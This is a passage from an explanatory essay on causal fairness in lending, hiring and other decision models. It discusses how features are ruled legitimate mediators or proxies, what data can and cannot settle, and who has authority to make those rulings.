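# Who decides which features a fairness-sensitive model may rely on: role assignment, appeals and periodic review

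## What does it mean to call a feature a legitimate mediator?

Banks, employers, welfare agencies and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit or release before trial. These models take in facts about a person, known as features (income, postcode, years of experience, prior arrests), and turn them into a score or a yes-or-no decision. In most countries the law forbids or limits different treatment based on protected attributes such as race, sex and age. A model's decisions can still differ by group after the protected attribute is deleted, because groups also differ on average in the remaining features. For example, a lender that never sees an applicant's race still sees their income and address, both of which may vary with race.

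People may accept that a lender approves fewer applicants from a poorer group when the difference comes about through income, but not when it comes about through postcode. Somebody therefore has to rule, for a given decision, whether each feature is an acceptable carrier of a group difference, an unacceptable one, or unaffected by the protected attribute. This is called role assignment. Its vocabulary comes partly from discrimination law and partly from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies how changing one thing would affect another.

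### Routes from a group to a decision

Suppose a diagram of a hypothetical lender's decisions shows the applicant's group, income and postcode, and the approval decision, with arrows for influence. One arrow runs directly from group to approval. Two other paths run from group to approval, one through income and one through postcode. Income and postcode are mediators because group membership influences them and they influence the decision.

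In a causal diagram, the arrow from group to income stands for a long history of schooling, hiring and housing, and researchers dispute whether race can be a cause in the sense the diagram requires. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) describe two positions in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl accepts questions about what would have happened to applicants "if they had been white", while the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins accept only questions about something one could actually do, such as changing the name on a CV. Mitchell and colleagues still find drawing the diagram useful because someone has to declare a route acceptable or unacceptable, which makes the value judgment explicit.

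The lender approves 70% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B. Suppose its model starts every applicant at a 28% chance of approval, then adds 40 percentage points for an income above a certain line, 20 for an address in a favoured postcode and 4 for membership of group A. In group A, 65% of applicants clear the income line and 60% live in favoured postcodes. In group B, the shares are 40% and 30%.

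The direct effect of group membership is the difference that would remain if both groups had the same incomes and postcodes, which is 4 points. The indirect effect is everything that travels through mediators. A path-specific effect is the part that travels along one chosen route:

- through income, a 25-point difference in how many applicants clear the line, times 0.40, which gives 10 points;
- through postcode, a 30-point difference times 0.20, which gives 6 points.

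The direct effect and the effects through income and postcode then add up to the 20-point gap. This assumes that income's contribution does not depend on postcode, that neither feature influences the other, and that nothing outside the diagram affects both group and approval.

In real models, the direct and indirect effects often don't add up to the total effect. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, simulated a hiring process with political belief as the protected attribute and with community service and place of residence as mediators. Being liberal changed the chance of hiring by −11.7 points directly, +13.5 through community service and +2.7 through residence. These effects sum to +4.5, but the total effect was +2.7. The two can differ because the hiring rule was a logistic curve, on which the same change in input moves the probability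 more near the middle than near the ends. Despite the positive total effect, the raw hiring gap was 8.4 points against liberals, largely because liberal candidates also tended to come from poorer backgrounds. A difference caused by a background factor tied to both the attribute and the outcome is called a spurious effect.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026) met a related difficulty in *PopResume* when they audited models that score CVs. The size of the effect through one set of mediators depended on whether the analyst switched that set before or after the other one. They averaged over the two orders, which makes the parts add up to the total again. Averaging is sensible but still a convention, and a lender that reported "10 points through income" from a real model would have made some choice of this kind.

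### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual technical names for acceptable and unacceptable mediators. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A proxy is a variable downstream of the attribute "that we choose to label as a proxy". Their examples of proxies are names, visual features and languages spoken at home, which correlate with the attribute and, in their view, should not affect the prediction.

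These definitions differ only in their verbs, "accept" and "choose". Income and postcode occupy the same position on the lender's diagram. A legitimate mediator is the same thing as a resolving variable, which other writers call an "allowed", "explaining" or "business-necessity" variable.

The standard illustration is graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s. Men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department, women did slightly better than men. If department choice is a resolving variable, the university bears little responsibility for the gap. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) write in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that using gender directly would certainly be unacceptable, whereas department choice "might be deemed acceptable". Someone who believed that the university had steered women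 away from the less competitive departments would not accept department choice as a resolving variable, and the admission figures could not prove them wrong.

Each label brings a test with it. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some route leads to it from the protected attribute without passing through a resolving variable. It shows proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to another value would change the distribution of decisions. Freedom from proxy discrimination means that, for all values p and p′ of the proxy P,

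P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)),

where R is the model's output and "do" marks a value that someone sets, as opposed to one that someone merely observes.

Dropping the proxy from the model does not always pass this test. If postcode affects the value of an applicant's home, and home value stays in the model, postcode still influences the score. For a linear model, Kilbertus and colleagues derive a correction that scores applicants on λ(X − βP), where X is home value, βP is the part of it that postcode contributes, and λ is a free weight. Awkwardly, the lender must keep collecting postcodes to make this correction.

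The definitions also differ in how they treat features that nobody has ruled on. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a skeptic, who treats every route from the attribute to the decision as a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it, and a benevolent observer, who accepts every route unless it runs through a designated proxy. Suppose that the law forbids the invented lender from using the direct route in any case, and that nobody has ruled on income or postcode. The skeptic then finds 20 points of the gap unacceptable and the benevolent observer finds 4, a 16-point difference that comes entirely from the choice of default.

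Labeling individual features doesn't settle how to treat a path that contains both a legitimate feature and a proxy. Income partly determines where people can afford to live, so a realistic diagram would have an arrow from income to postcode. Suppose the lender's policy treats income as legitimate and postcode as a proxy. The path from group to income to postcode to approval then passes the skeptic's test because it goes through income, but fails the proxy test because it also goes through postcode. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a full treatment would judge the legitimacy of every path separately, but they rightly call that tedious in practice. A policy that labels only features still needs a rule for mixed paths, or two auditors can interpret it in opposite ways.

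### Marking each pathway 0 or 1

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) propose judging each causal pathway between the protected attribute and the prediction. A pathway is marked 1 if it belongs to the business-necessity set, meaning that the decision-maker may let it carry a group difference, and 0 if not. A ruling on a whole model is then a string of zeros and ones. For the lender, with the direct pathway fixed at 0, there are four possible rulings.

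| Ruling | Direct, income, postcode | Acceptable gap | Unacceptable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature legitimate | 0, 0, 0 | 0 points | 20 points |
| Income only | 0, 1, 0 | 10 points | 10 points |
| Postcode only | 0, 0, 1 | 6 points | 14 points |
| Both legitimate | 0, 1, 1 | 16 points | 4 points |

The applicants, data, model and approval rates are the same in every row. An auditor could report that the lender has a 20-point or a 4-point problem without changing any of the data, and each report would be correct under its own ruling.

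A pathway marked 1 is permitted, but in Plečko and Bareinboim's scheme its effect on the model's output should equal its effect on the real outcome, here repayment. If income differences between the groups produce a 10-point difference in repayment, the model's output may also differ by 10 points through income. If they produce only a 7-point difference in repayment and the model's output still differs by 10, the ruling does not cover the extra 3 points. The table assumes that the two effects are equal.

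This requirement ties the marks to two statistical criteria. Statistical parity holds when the prediction is independent of the group, so that the lender approves the same share of A and B. Predictive parity holds when people with the same prediction have the same real outcomes regardless of group, so that applicants with equal scores repay at equal rates. Except in degenerate cases, no model can satisfy both when the groups' real outcomes differ, and people have often concluded that one must choose between them. Plečko and Bareinboim place the criteria at opposite ends of a range. With every pathway at 0, nothing may pass from group to prediction, which gives statistical parity. With every pathway at 1, the prediction reproduces all the variation that exists in the world, which gives predictive parity. Rulings that mark some pathways 0 and others 1 fall between the two.

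Full predictive parity, at one end of that line, would need a 1 on the direct route as well, meaning that group membership's direct effect on the prediction must match its direct effect on repayment. The hypothetical lender requires the direct effect on the prediction to be zero, so it can reach that end only if group membership has no direct effect on repayment.

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the scheme to records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used predictions of re-offending from a company called Northpointe. They built predictors under four different business-necessity sets. The empty set produced the smallest racial difference in predictions and the worst predictive parity. The fullest set produced the largest difference and the best predictive parity, and its predictions were more accurate. They also tested Northpointe's predictions against a hypothetical court ruling that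 permitted only differences tied to age and gender. The predictions failed, with a direct effect of race of about 6 points and an indirect effect of nearly 8 through juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. A later paper, *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024), assumes a court that also accepts the route through the criminal record. Under that ruling, only the direct effect counted against the underlying score. The later audit separates the score from the cut-off that turns it into a decision, so the two are not fully comparable, but whether the criminal-record route counted against Northpointe depended mostly on which ruling was assumed.

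Yes-or-no decisions need a separate ruling on whether a legitimate mediator may carry the disparity that the cut-off adds. Plecko and Bareinboim describe a firm that has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones. If a model predicts these rates perfectly and the firm then hires everyone at or above 50%, it will hire every man and no woman. The cut-off turns a 2-point difference into a 100-point difference, with no new information about anybody. They therefore distinguish a weak and a strong form of business necessity. Under the weak form, a pathway may carry only the difference that exists in the real outcome. Under the strong form, it may also carry the difference that the cut-off adds. A policy for yes-or-no decisions that lists only "income: legitimate" leaves open which form applies.

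Yu and colleagues offer some evidence from hiring on how often marking a mediator as legitimate or not would change an audit's findings outside toy examples. They generated about 61,000 synthetic CVs from US population statistics and had language and vision models of the GPT-4o generation score them. They split the mediators into qualifications (education, experience) and demographic signals (name, address). In 53 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, CV format and protected attribute, they found significant effects through both sets. In those cases, moving a feature from one set to the other could change how much of the difference an auditor would excuse. The effect ran purely through qualifications in only 6 cases, and purely through names and addresses in another 6.

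*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) provides a real decomposition for lending to compare with the invented one, though it is a single-author working paper and deserves some caution. It analyses 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State from 2022 and finds a racial gap of 7.9 percentage points in denials. About 77% of the gap, or 6 points, ran through financial mediators such as the ratio of debt to income. Rajamanickam treats the remaining 1.8 points as a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination, but that reading depends on causal assumptions, and the remainder also includes any effect that runs through features he did not measure. He calls the financial features legitimate and, in the same abstract, describes what flows through them as structural inequality. Both descriptions can be true, so whether the 6 points are acceptable depends on which one the person making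 the ruling thinks should govern a mortgage decision.

### The legal terms

Four terms from discrimination law recur throughout the subject. The definitions below follow US usage, where most of the technical literature takes its examples.

Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected attribute or a proxy for it. Causal researchers usually match it to the attribute's direct effect. This is roughly right, but a lender who picked postcodes because of their racial make-up would also be guilty of disparate treatment.

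A neutral practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than others. Where the law recognises disparate impact claims, such a practice is unlawful unless the decision-maker can justify it. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) lists US statutes on employment, lending and housing as the usual basis for these claims.

That justification is business necessity, which means that the practice serves a valid need of the decision at hand. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) notes that the term has no exact description, and *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) reports a long debate over its scope, in which the broadest view counts any policy that raises profits. On that view, almost every feature that predicts well would be a legitimate mediator, leaving few to count as proxies. The idea of prohibiting a proxy that predicts well only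 makes sense if business necessity means something narrower than profit.

A less discriminatory alternative is another model or practice that serves the same need with a smaller group difference. In a lawsuit, the claimant first shows a disparity, the defendant then argues that the practice is a business necessity, and the claimant may respond with an alternative. A yes-or-no role assignment does not include this comparison with alternatives. Suppose a lender persuades a court that using income is a business necessity, and the claimant then produces a model that uses the ratio of debt to income, predicts repayment equally well and has a group difference of 6 points instead of 10. The lender can lose even though income is a legitimate mediator, because that role protects a feature only against the objection that it should not be used at all.

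### One feature, several roles

The defence in the employment statute requires a practice to be "job-related for the position in question", which ties the justification to a particular job. A heavy-lifting requirement may be fair for a warehouse job but indefensible for a desk job at the same company.

Whether a feature is a legitimate mediator depends on the decision being made, and examples in the research literature differ accordingly. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) treats age as the protected attribute in a lending example, where a 25-year-old's loan decision should stay the same under a hypothetical change of age. In the first imagined Broward County ruling, age is one of the few things the court allows a model to use. Address is a proxy in the simulated hiring process of Binkyte and colleagues and in the CV audit of Yu and colleagues,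 while Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a variable that the protected attribute does not cause at all. An insurer pricing flood cover has an obvious reason to ask for an address, while an employer filling an office job usually has none. A list of "fair features" that doesn't name the decision is therefore close to meaningless. Each entry needs to specify it, as in "postcode, in flood pricing" or "postcode, in hiring", because the same feature may be acceptable in one and not in the other.

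Yu and colleagues describe their split between qualifications and proxies as one plausible version among several, warn against applying it to other countries, and call the fairness of a pathway a normative question. Wasif and colleagues' software flags features affected by the protected attribute, then enforces a sorting into unaffected features, permitted mediators and impermissible proxies. It takes the final sorting from a policy that somebody else has declared. *Causal Humility*, a 2026 proposal for documenting such analyses, would have auditors record the permissibility of a pathway as an assumption tied to one fairness claim about one decision setting and population.

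## Can data settle which features are legitimate?

Researchers have tried several kinds of measurement to separate acceptable features from unacceptable ones. Each helps with part of the ruling but still requires a value judgment, sometimes one that is hard to spot. A lender can consult its records of who applied, what score each applicant received and who repaid, and a ruling made without such evidence can look arbitrary. But someone still needs the authority to decide which features are acceptable.

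### Two worlds with the same records

Many fairness tests are observational, meaning they use only the recorded frequencies of groups, features, scores and outcomes. One popular test, equalized odds, requires applicants who repay to have the same distribution of scores in every group, and likewise for applicants who default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who proposed this test in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, also found a limit on what observational tests can do. They describe two imaginary worlds, which translate easily to lending.

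In the language world, repayment depends on an applicant's group and is reflected in their financial activity. Group also determines their home language, which has no other connection to repayment. The most accurate score combines financial activity with home language, which helps only because it reveals the group. In the income world, group affects income, and income alone affects repayment, so the most accurate score is just income. Many people would reject the language score as profiling but accept the income score.

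The two scores can nevertheless produce identical records. In the language world, group, A, and repayment, Y, are each coded as 1 or −1, and half the applicants are in each group. The log-odds of repayment are 2A, so 88% of the group with A = 1 repay, as do 12% of the other group. Financial activity, X, is Y plus noise from a standard bell curve. Seeing X adds 2X to the log-odds, bringing them to 2(A + X). The best score is therefore A + X, and the lender can get A from home language.

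In the income world, suppose that incomes, suitably scaled, have the same distribution within each group as A + X had, and that the log-odds of repayment are twice the income. A table of everyone's group, score and repayment then looks the same in both worlds. For instance, applicants with a score of 1 repay 88% of the time in both worlds, whichever group they belong to.

Any test computed from that table must give both scores the same result. Both fail equalized odds. To pass it in the income world, the lender would have to subtract A from everyone's income, so that a member of the richer group scored lower than a member of the poorer group with the same income. Adding the features to the table doesn't help much, because some datasets with language, activity and income columns fit both causal stories. An auditor could distinguish the two worlds only by knowing what the columns mean and how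 they came about.

Kilbertus and colleagues proved a version of this result for role assignments. Even after people have ruled on which variables are resolving, no observational criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. So records alone can't replace the ruling, and they can't always show whether a model complies with it.

Despite the theorem, observational data can separate the two worlds if one assumes faithfulness, which roughly means that when two things are unrelated in the data, it is because an arrow is missing, not because effects happen to cancel. The language world violates this assumption. Once the lender knows the score, knowing the group does not improve its prediction of repayment, even though an arrow runs from group to repayment. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such cases arise naturally when people design predictors.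 A score that predicts as well as possible already includes any predictive information that group could add. Faithfulness is therefore least reliable for the kind of score that lenders try to build.

### What does an arrow from sex or race stand for?

A causal diagram supplies the information that the table lacks, but people also disagree about the diagrams. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, lists ten questions that society must answer before a demand for fair algorithms has a definite meaning. One concerns the assumptions behind a causal structure, and another the use of human attributes as causes.

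In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) challenge modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without disturbing the others. Analysts need this assumption to calculate a direct effect. For example, to find the direct effect of sex on admission to Berkeley, analysts hold the choice of department fixed and switch the applicant's sex. This presumes that sex would still be the same thing, with the same effects, in a world where it had no connection with what people study.

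Their analogy is religion. Imagine a diagram with arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection and belief in papal infallibility. If the diagram is modular, every Catholic could switch from Sunday Mass to a Saturday service at a synagogue, and Catholicism would remain what it is now. This is absurd, because these practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism consists of, as hydrogen and oxygen are part of water, rather than effects it causes. The argument is about Catholicism as a category, so an individual Catholic can still skip Mass.

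Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex and race work in the same way. They regard the fact that more men than women apply to mathematics departments as part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. They argue that a university that rejected women would be discriminating, while one that rejected people with attached earlobes would merely be odd, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and employers thought less of them, rejecting them would be discriminatory too. On this view, the direct effect is wrongful because of the indirect effects that an analyst strips away.

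If this is right, there is no clear line between acting on sex and acting on a mediator such as department choice, and marking the direct route 0 and the department route 1 separates things that belong together. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say it would take a moral theory to conclude that every use of such a feature is wrong, and they don't draw that conclusion. They propose diagrams of what makes up a category, so that people can argue about which parts a decision may act on. The objection is persuasive against treating a direct effect as the whole of discrimination. It is less useful to a lender with a list of 200 features, because they leave open how to establish that a given feature is part of a category.

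Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, reply by narrowing the question so that nobody has to say what a woman would have been like had she been born a man. The analyst imagines changing how a particular decision-maker perceives a person's sex, rather than the sex itself, at a stated time and by stated means, such as the name on a CV. The analyst treats everything fixed before that moment as the applicant's background, and compares applicants with the same background whom the employer perceives differently.

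This makes the calculation meaningful, but the choice of moment now determines which features are legitimate. Rahmattalabi and Xiang say that once the analyst has defined the intervention, all the earlier variables can count as legitimate. Suppose that interviewers mark women down and the employer then hires on interview scores. If the analyst sets the moment at the final decision, the interview score is a legitimate feature and the hiring looks fair. But if the moment is when the employer first reads the CV, the score is a product of perceived sex, and holding it constant would hide the discrimination. Rahmattalabi and Xiang acknowledge that a later moment makes the statistical assumptions more plausible but misses earlier discrimination.

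Whether a feature is legitimate also depends on how the lender learns an applicant's race. Applicants have their postcodes before they apply, so postcode would count as legitimate background unless the lender infers race from it. In that case, postcode is part of the intervention.

The calculation also needs assumptions that data can't fully check. The two groups must not differ in hidden ways once their recorded backgrounds match, and one applicant's treatment must not affect another's. For example, a recruiter who has just seen three excellent women in a row may judge the fourth differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably still object, since they find the same mistake in most interpretations of experiments that swap names on CVs. But the smaller question seems good enough for an employer who wants to know whether its recruiters respond to names.

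### A threshold for proxies

Another approach measures how much a feature reveals about group membership, without using causal diagrams. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes such a test. Sharma works for Upstart, a US company that runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

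The test handles one feature and one group at a time:

1. Find the group's share of all applicants, π.
2. Divide the feature's values into regions, such as ten equal-sized bands of income or the separate categories of an occupation field.
3. Calculate the group's share of the applicants in each region, and keep the largest share.
4. Choose a strength of evidence, B, and compute the threshold T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ).
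5. Flag the feature as a proxy if the largest share is at least T.

B is a Bayes factor. It states how many times more common a region must be among members of the group than among everyone else. Before looking at the feature, the odds that an applicant belongs to the group are π/(1 − π). Multiplying these odds by B and turning the result back into a probability gives T. With B = 19, the thresholds are:

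| Group's share of applicants | Threshold T at B = 19 | B implied by a fixed 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.37 | 614 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 19 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 4.75 |

Sharma doesn't use one threshold for everyone because, as the last column shows, a flat 95% rule would almost never flag a feature that reveals who belongs to a small minority.

Checking the region of a feature that most reveals group membership is better than checking an average. In one of Sharma's simulations, a group was concentrated in a narrow band of an otherwise uninformative feature. The correlation between feature and group stayed at 0.02 even at the strongest setting, while the largest regional share reached 0.91. A model flexible enough to find that band could treat the people in it differently, and a correlation check would have missed that risk.

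The choice of B is a policy decision, and Sharma says it should reflect the organisation's position and expertise. This choice can reverse a result. In census data from California, Sharma tested education against the category "some other race", which made up 11.7% of the sample. Among people without a high-school diploma, the group's share was at least 0.29 after allowing for sampling error. With B = 3, the threshold is 0.28 and education counts as a proxy. With B = 19, the value in Sharma's simulations, the threshold would be 0.72 and education would pass.

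The size of the regions matters just as much. If one region holds everybody, its share is π and no feature can fail, but if each region holds one person, some region has a share of 100% and every feature fails. Suppose a group makes up 20% of all applicants but 90% of those in a band that holds 1% of all applicants. At B = 19 the threshold is 83%, so the feature fails if the band is its own region. If the band is part of an otherwise typical region that holds 10% of applicants, the group's share of that region is only about 27% and the feature passes.

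Sharma exempts credit scores, which differ clearly between groups, because reviewers have agreed that they are acceptable. He suggests using the Bayes factors of such features as reference points when setting the threshold B. A lender that follows this advice will tend to choose a threshold that its accepted features can pass. That may be sensible policy, but the threshold then depends on the earlier decision to accept those features and can't serve as independent evidence for it. Sharma also suggests high, medium and low risk tiers, which resemble the red, yellow and green variable lists that some lenders already keep.

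US lenders often can't use the test properly on postcodes, perhaps the most disputed feature. They rarely know an applicant's race and usually estimate it from surname and address. The estimates blur the regional shares, so a true share of 95% might appear as 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but this correction fails when the feature under test was also used to estimate race, as postcodes often are.

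Several features can also each stay below the threshold but together reveal the protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures this joint effect by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. This method catches combinations, but it produces a single figure for the whole dataset, so it doesn't show which feature to remove.

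Sharma's test measures whether a feature reveals a person's group and, by design, leaves out repayment. There can still be a good reason to include a feature that fails. Income could fail the test in a very unequal city, and somebody would still have to decide whether lenders there may use it.

### A decomposition from intensive care

Sometimes people already agree that one way that group membership affects decisions is unacceptable, but don't know how large the effect is. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high for dark-skinned patients, so a doctor who trusts the reading may underestimate how much help such a patient needs. Few people would defend this error as a legitimate reason for treating patients differently.

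*Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the effect of race on invasive ventilation runs through oxygen measurements. It uses 37,222 intensive-care admissions from hospitals across the US, recorded in the eICU database, and 4,897 from a single Boston hospital, recorded in the MIMIC-IV database. The path-specific effect compares the treatment expected for Black patients with the treatment expected if their oxygen measurements had been those of White patients with otherwise similar clinical results.

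| Effect through oxygen measurements, Black relative to White patients | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 points (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 points (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Duration of first ventilation | +2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The route had very little effect on who received ventilation and a larger effect on how long it lasted. The intervals look surprisingly narrow for the Boston data, which include only about 400 Black patients, and they don't account for mistakes in the causal diagram. If some unrecorded condition affected both the oxygen measurements and the other clinical results, nobody could recover the effect from these data.

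The 7.4 hours also reflect more than device error. Zhang and colleagues included patients' true arterial oxygen in the route, along with the oximeter reading and the gap between the two, and they note that true oxygen isn't unfair in itself. So even in a case where almost everyone agrees on what is wrong, the route they could estimate included more than people object to.

### What a causal ruling can cost

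Data can also show what follows from enforcing a ruling. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) studied this for a college with a limited number of places. The college's decision-makers want to admit students who will graduate, and they want racial diversity. They weigh these two goals differently but agree on which applicants within each group are stronger. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy, within the same limit on places, is better by every decision-maker's standard. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that, for almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness, or any of several other causal criteria, is strongly Pareto dominated.

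They illustrate the theorem with 100,000 simulated applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test score. Suppose the college accepts differences that come through preparation but rejects those that come from the direct effect of opportunities on test scores, which might reflect access to coaching. Then the only policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance.

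A short proof shows that this fairness requirement can force every applicant to have the same chance of admission. It requires each applicant's chance to equal the average chance of the applicants they might have been if their race had been different along the forbidden route. For the type of applicant with the highest chance, that average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum chance. If these applicants could have had any test score, the average includes every applicant of the other race, so all of them must have the maximum chance. Everyone else's chance must equal an average over that same group, so it is the maximum too.

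The lottery depends on two strong conditions. Fairness must hold separately for every combination of race and test score, and any score must be possible after the imagined change of race. If changing race would shift everyone's score by the same amount, the college could satisfy the ruling with a different cut-off for each race. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect it to be rare. Some versions of path-specific fairness avoid the lottery by comparing broader classes of applicants, though the resulting policies are still typically dominated. The general theorem also excludes populations in which many applicants are worth exactly the same to the college. A weaker criterion requires only that rejected applicants of each race would have graduated at equal rates. Policies that meet it can avoid being dominated in some populations, but not in the simulated one.

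One can also avoid the lottery by asking Rahmattalabi and Xiang's question. Applicants have their test scores before the committee perceives their race, so the scores would count as legitimate background. A more basic reply is that the theorem covers only the number of graduates and diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong to reward expensive coaching is appealing to neither, so a shortage of graduates doesn't show that they are mistaken. The theorem is a stronger objection to defending causal constraints as a way of helping a disadvantaged group, because some other policy would both admit more of that group and produce more graduates.

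### What data can add to a ruling

Evidence about what a feature means is probably the most useful kind, and the easiest to overlook. Length of credit history, for example, helps predict repayment, but it also indicates age, since a 22-year-old can't have a 30-year record. Sharma suggests capping such a feature so that it reveals less about age but keeps some of its predictive value. A reviewer who sees only a correlation, without knowing what the column records, can't consider that option and can only choose whether to keep the column or drop it.

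Measurement error matters in the outcome as well as in the features. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged training data from seven public datasets. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, changed favourable outcomes in that group to unfavourable ones, and strengthened or weakened the proxies. They tested the resulting models on undamaged data. Missing group members did less harm than the literature usually suggests, while proxies combined with biased outcomes could do far more harm, because a proxy allows a model to find the group and apply the bias to it. Before deciding whether a model may use postcode, a lender should therefore check that its records of defaults are equally accurate for each group. The check also matters for Plečko and Bareinboim's condition that an approved pathway carry only the difference found in the real outcome, since a biased record of repayment would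 make too large a difference look justified.

Pathway effects may also vary between datasets. The oxygen pathway added about three times as many hours in the Boston hospital as in the multi-hospital data, and the direct effect of race on duration had opposite signs in the two datasets. A lender that justifies a feature with an effect measured in one region or year has little evidence about that effect in another.

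The size of each pathway shows where a ruling matters most. For the invented lender, more depends on the ruling about income than on the one about postcode. Statistical software such as Wasif and colleagues' can rank candidate features for review, and an analyst can estimate how much worse the model would perform without each one. One measure of performance is AUC, which describes how well a model ranks people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Sharma's Californian data, removing education lowered the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Whether that loss is acceptable in exchange for a model that reveals less about race depends on what the model is for and who is harmed by its mistakes.

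## Who could decide, and by what authority?

Lenders and insurers most need rulings on features that people disagree about and that no statute settles. Plečko and Bareinboim write that the set of legitimate causal pathways is "usually fixed through societal consensus and legal requirements", which is true of easy cases such as race. A US lender doesn't need anyone to rule on race, because a 1974 statute forbids creditors to discriminate on it.

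US car insurers began using credit scores to set prices in the early 1990s. Federal law let them consult credit records, and state laws mainly required that price differences reflect differences in expected costs. State regulators learned of the practice from routine price filings and from drivers whose premiums had risen, in some cases doubling. Insurers had started charging more for a poor credit history before anyone with public authority had considered whether that was acceptable. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat has studied the decades of argument that followed. When the law is silent or permissive and people disagree, whoever builds the model decides by default which features it may use.

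Legal requirements can also be too vague to settle a case. In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a state government that prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because they have done best in the past. This preference disadvantages African-American applicants. Its legality depends on whether it is justified, but lawyers dispute what counts as a justification. Agreeing on the aim may not settle a case either. People who all want employers to hire more Black applicants still disagree about whether employers should see criminal records, because they disagree about what employers would do if they couldn't see them.

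Someone has to decide which features a model may use, and their claim to that authority can rest on expertise, accountability or consent. Expertise means knowing what a feature records and what it predicts. Accountability means that others can make the decision-maker answer for the consequences, for example by suing them or voting them out. Consent means that the people affected have agreed to the decision, or at least to who makes it.

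The stakes are higher when people cannot go elsewhere. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, notes that governments often have a legal duty to base decisions on good reasons, partly because people cannot turn to a rival government. Private companies usually have no such duty, but the chapter holds that an employer or lender still owes applicants reasons when the stakes are high, out of respect for their interests. Both a benefits agency and a lender need a mandate, though the agency probably needs a stronger one.

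### The organisation that runs the model

The organisation's own staff usually know the most about the features. They chose them, know which are unreliable and can estimate how much worse the model would perform without each one. The organisation would also be the defendant in a discrimination case over the model, so it has a reason to be careful.

However, the company also profits from features that predict well, so it has a reason to find them legitimate. A lawyer for the insurer Allstate told Congress in 2003 that the company relied on the predictive power of credit scores, not on an explanation for it. A company could defend any predictive feature this way. The threat of a lawsuit corrects for this only if outsiders can see what the model does, and insurers treated their scoring models as trade secrets.

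Defenders of company control can reply that outsiders would make worse rulings because they know less about the data. That is a good reason to let the company propose roles and supply the evidence, but a weaker reason to let it approve its own proposals.

Saying that "the company decides" also leaves open who in the company decides. When a policy is vague, programmers have to fill the gaps themselves, which the textbook chapter describes as "effectively usurping the authority to define policy". In lending, business executives often have the final say. A company that claims authority on the ground that it is accountable needs a named policy owner, so that outsiders can tell whom to hold to account.

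### A regulator that rules on requests

Chockler and Halpern propose a division of labour between a bank and a regulator:

1. The regulator lists the protected attributes, usually taking them from the law.
2. The bank asks applicants for these attributes, while telling them that it will not use the answers to decide.
3. The bank builds its model and discloses what data it collects, where the data come from, which inputs enter the model and how it computes each input. It can keep the rest of the model secret.
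4. The bank asks the regulator to allow certain inputs, such as salary, and presents evidence that it needs them.
5. The regulator grants or refuses the request, then tests the model through black-box access, which means that she can feed it inputs and see its decisions.

The regulator must know how the bank computes its inputs because an allowed variable, or legitimate mediator, can hide a forbidden one. For example, the bank might be allowed to use salary and convert foreign salaries into its own units. If it also changes the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women, 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321, and the "salary" column now gives the model every applicant's sex.

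The regulator also checks the inputs that she has not allowed. They should reveal almost nothing about a protected attribute beyond what the allowed inputs already reveal. To check this, she estimates the chance that an applicant is, say, a woman in two ways: p uses only the allowed inputs, while q uses the other inputs as well. For every combination of inputs that enough applicants share, the test requires

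|p − q| < ε × s,

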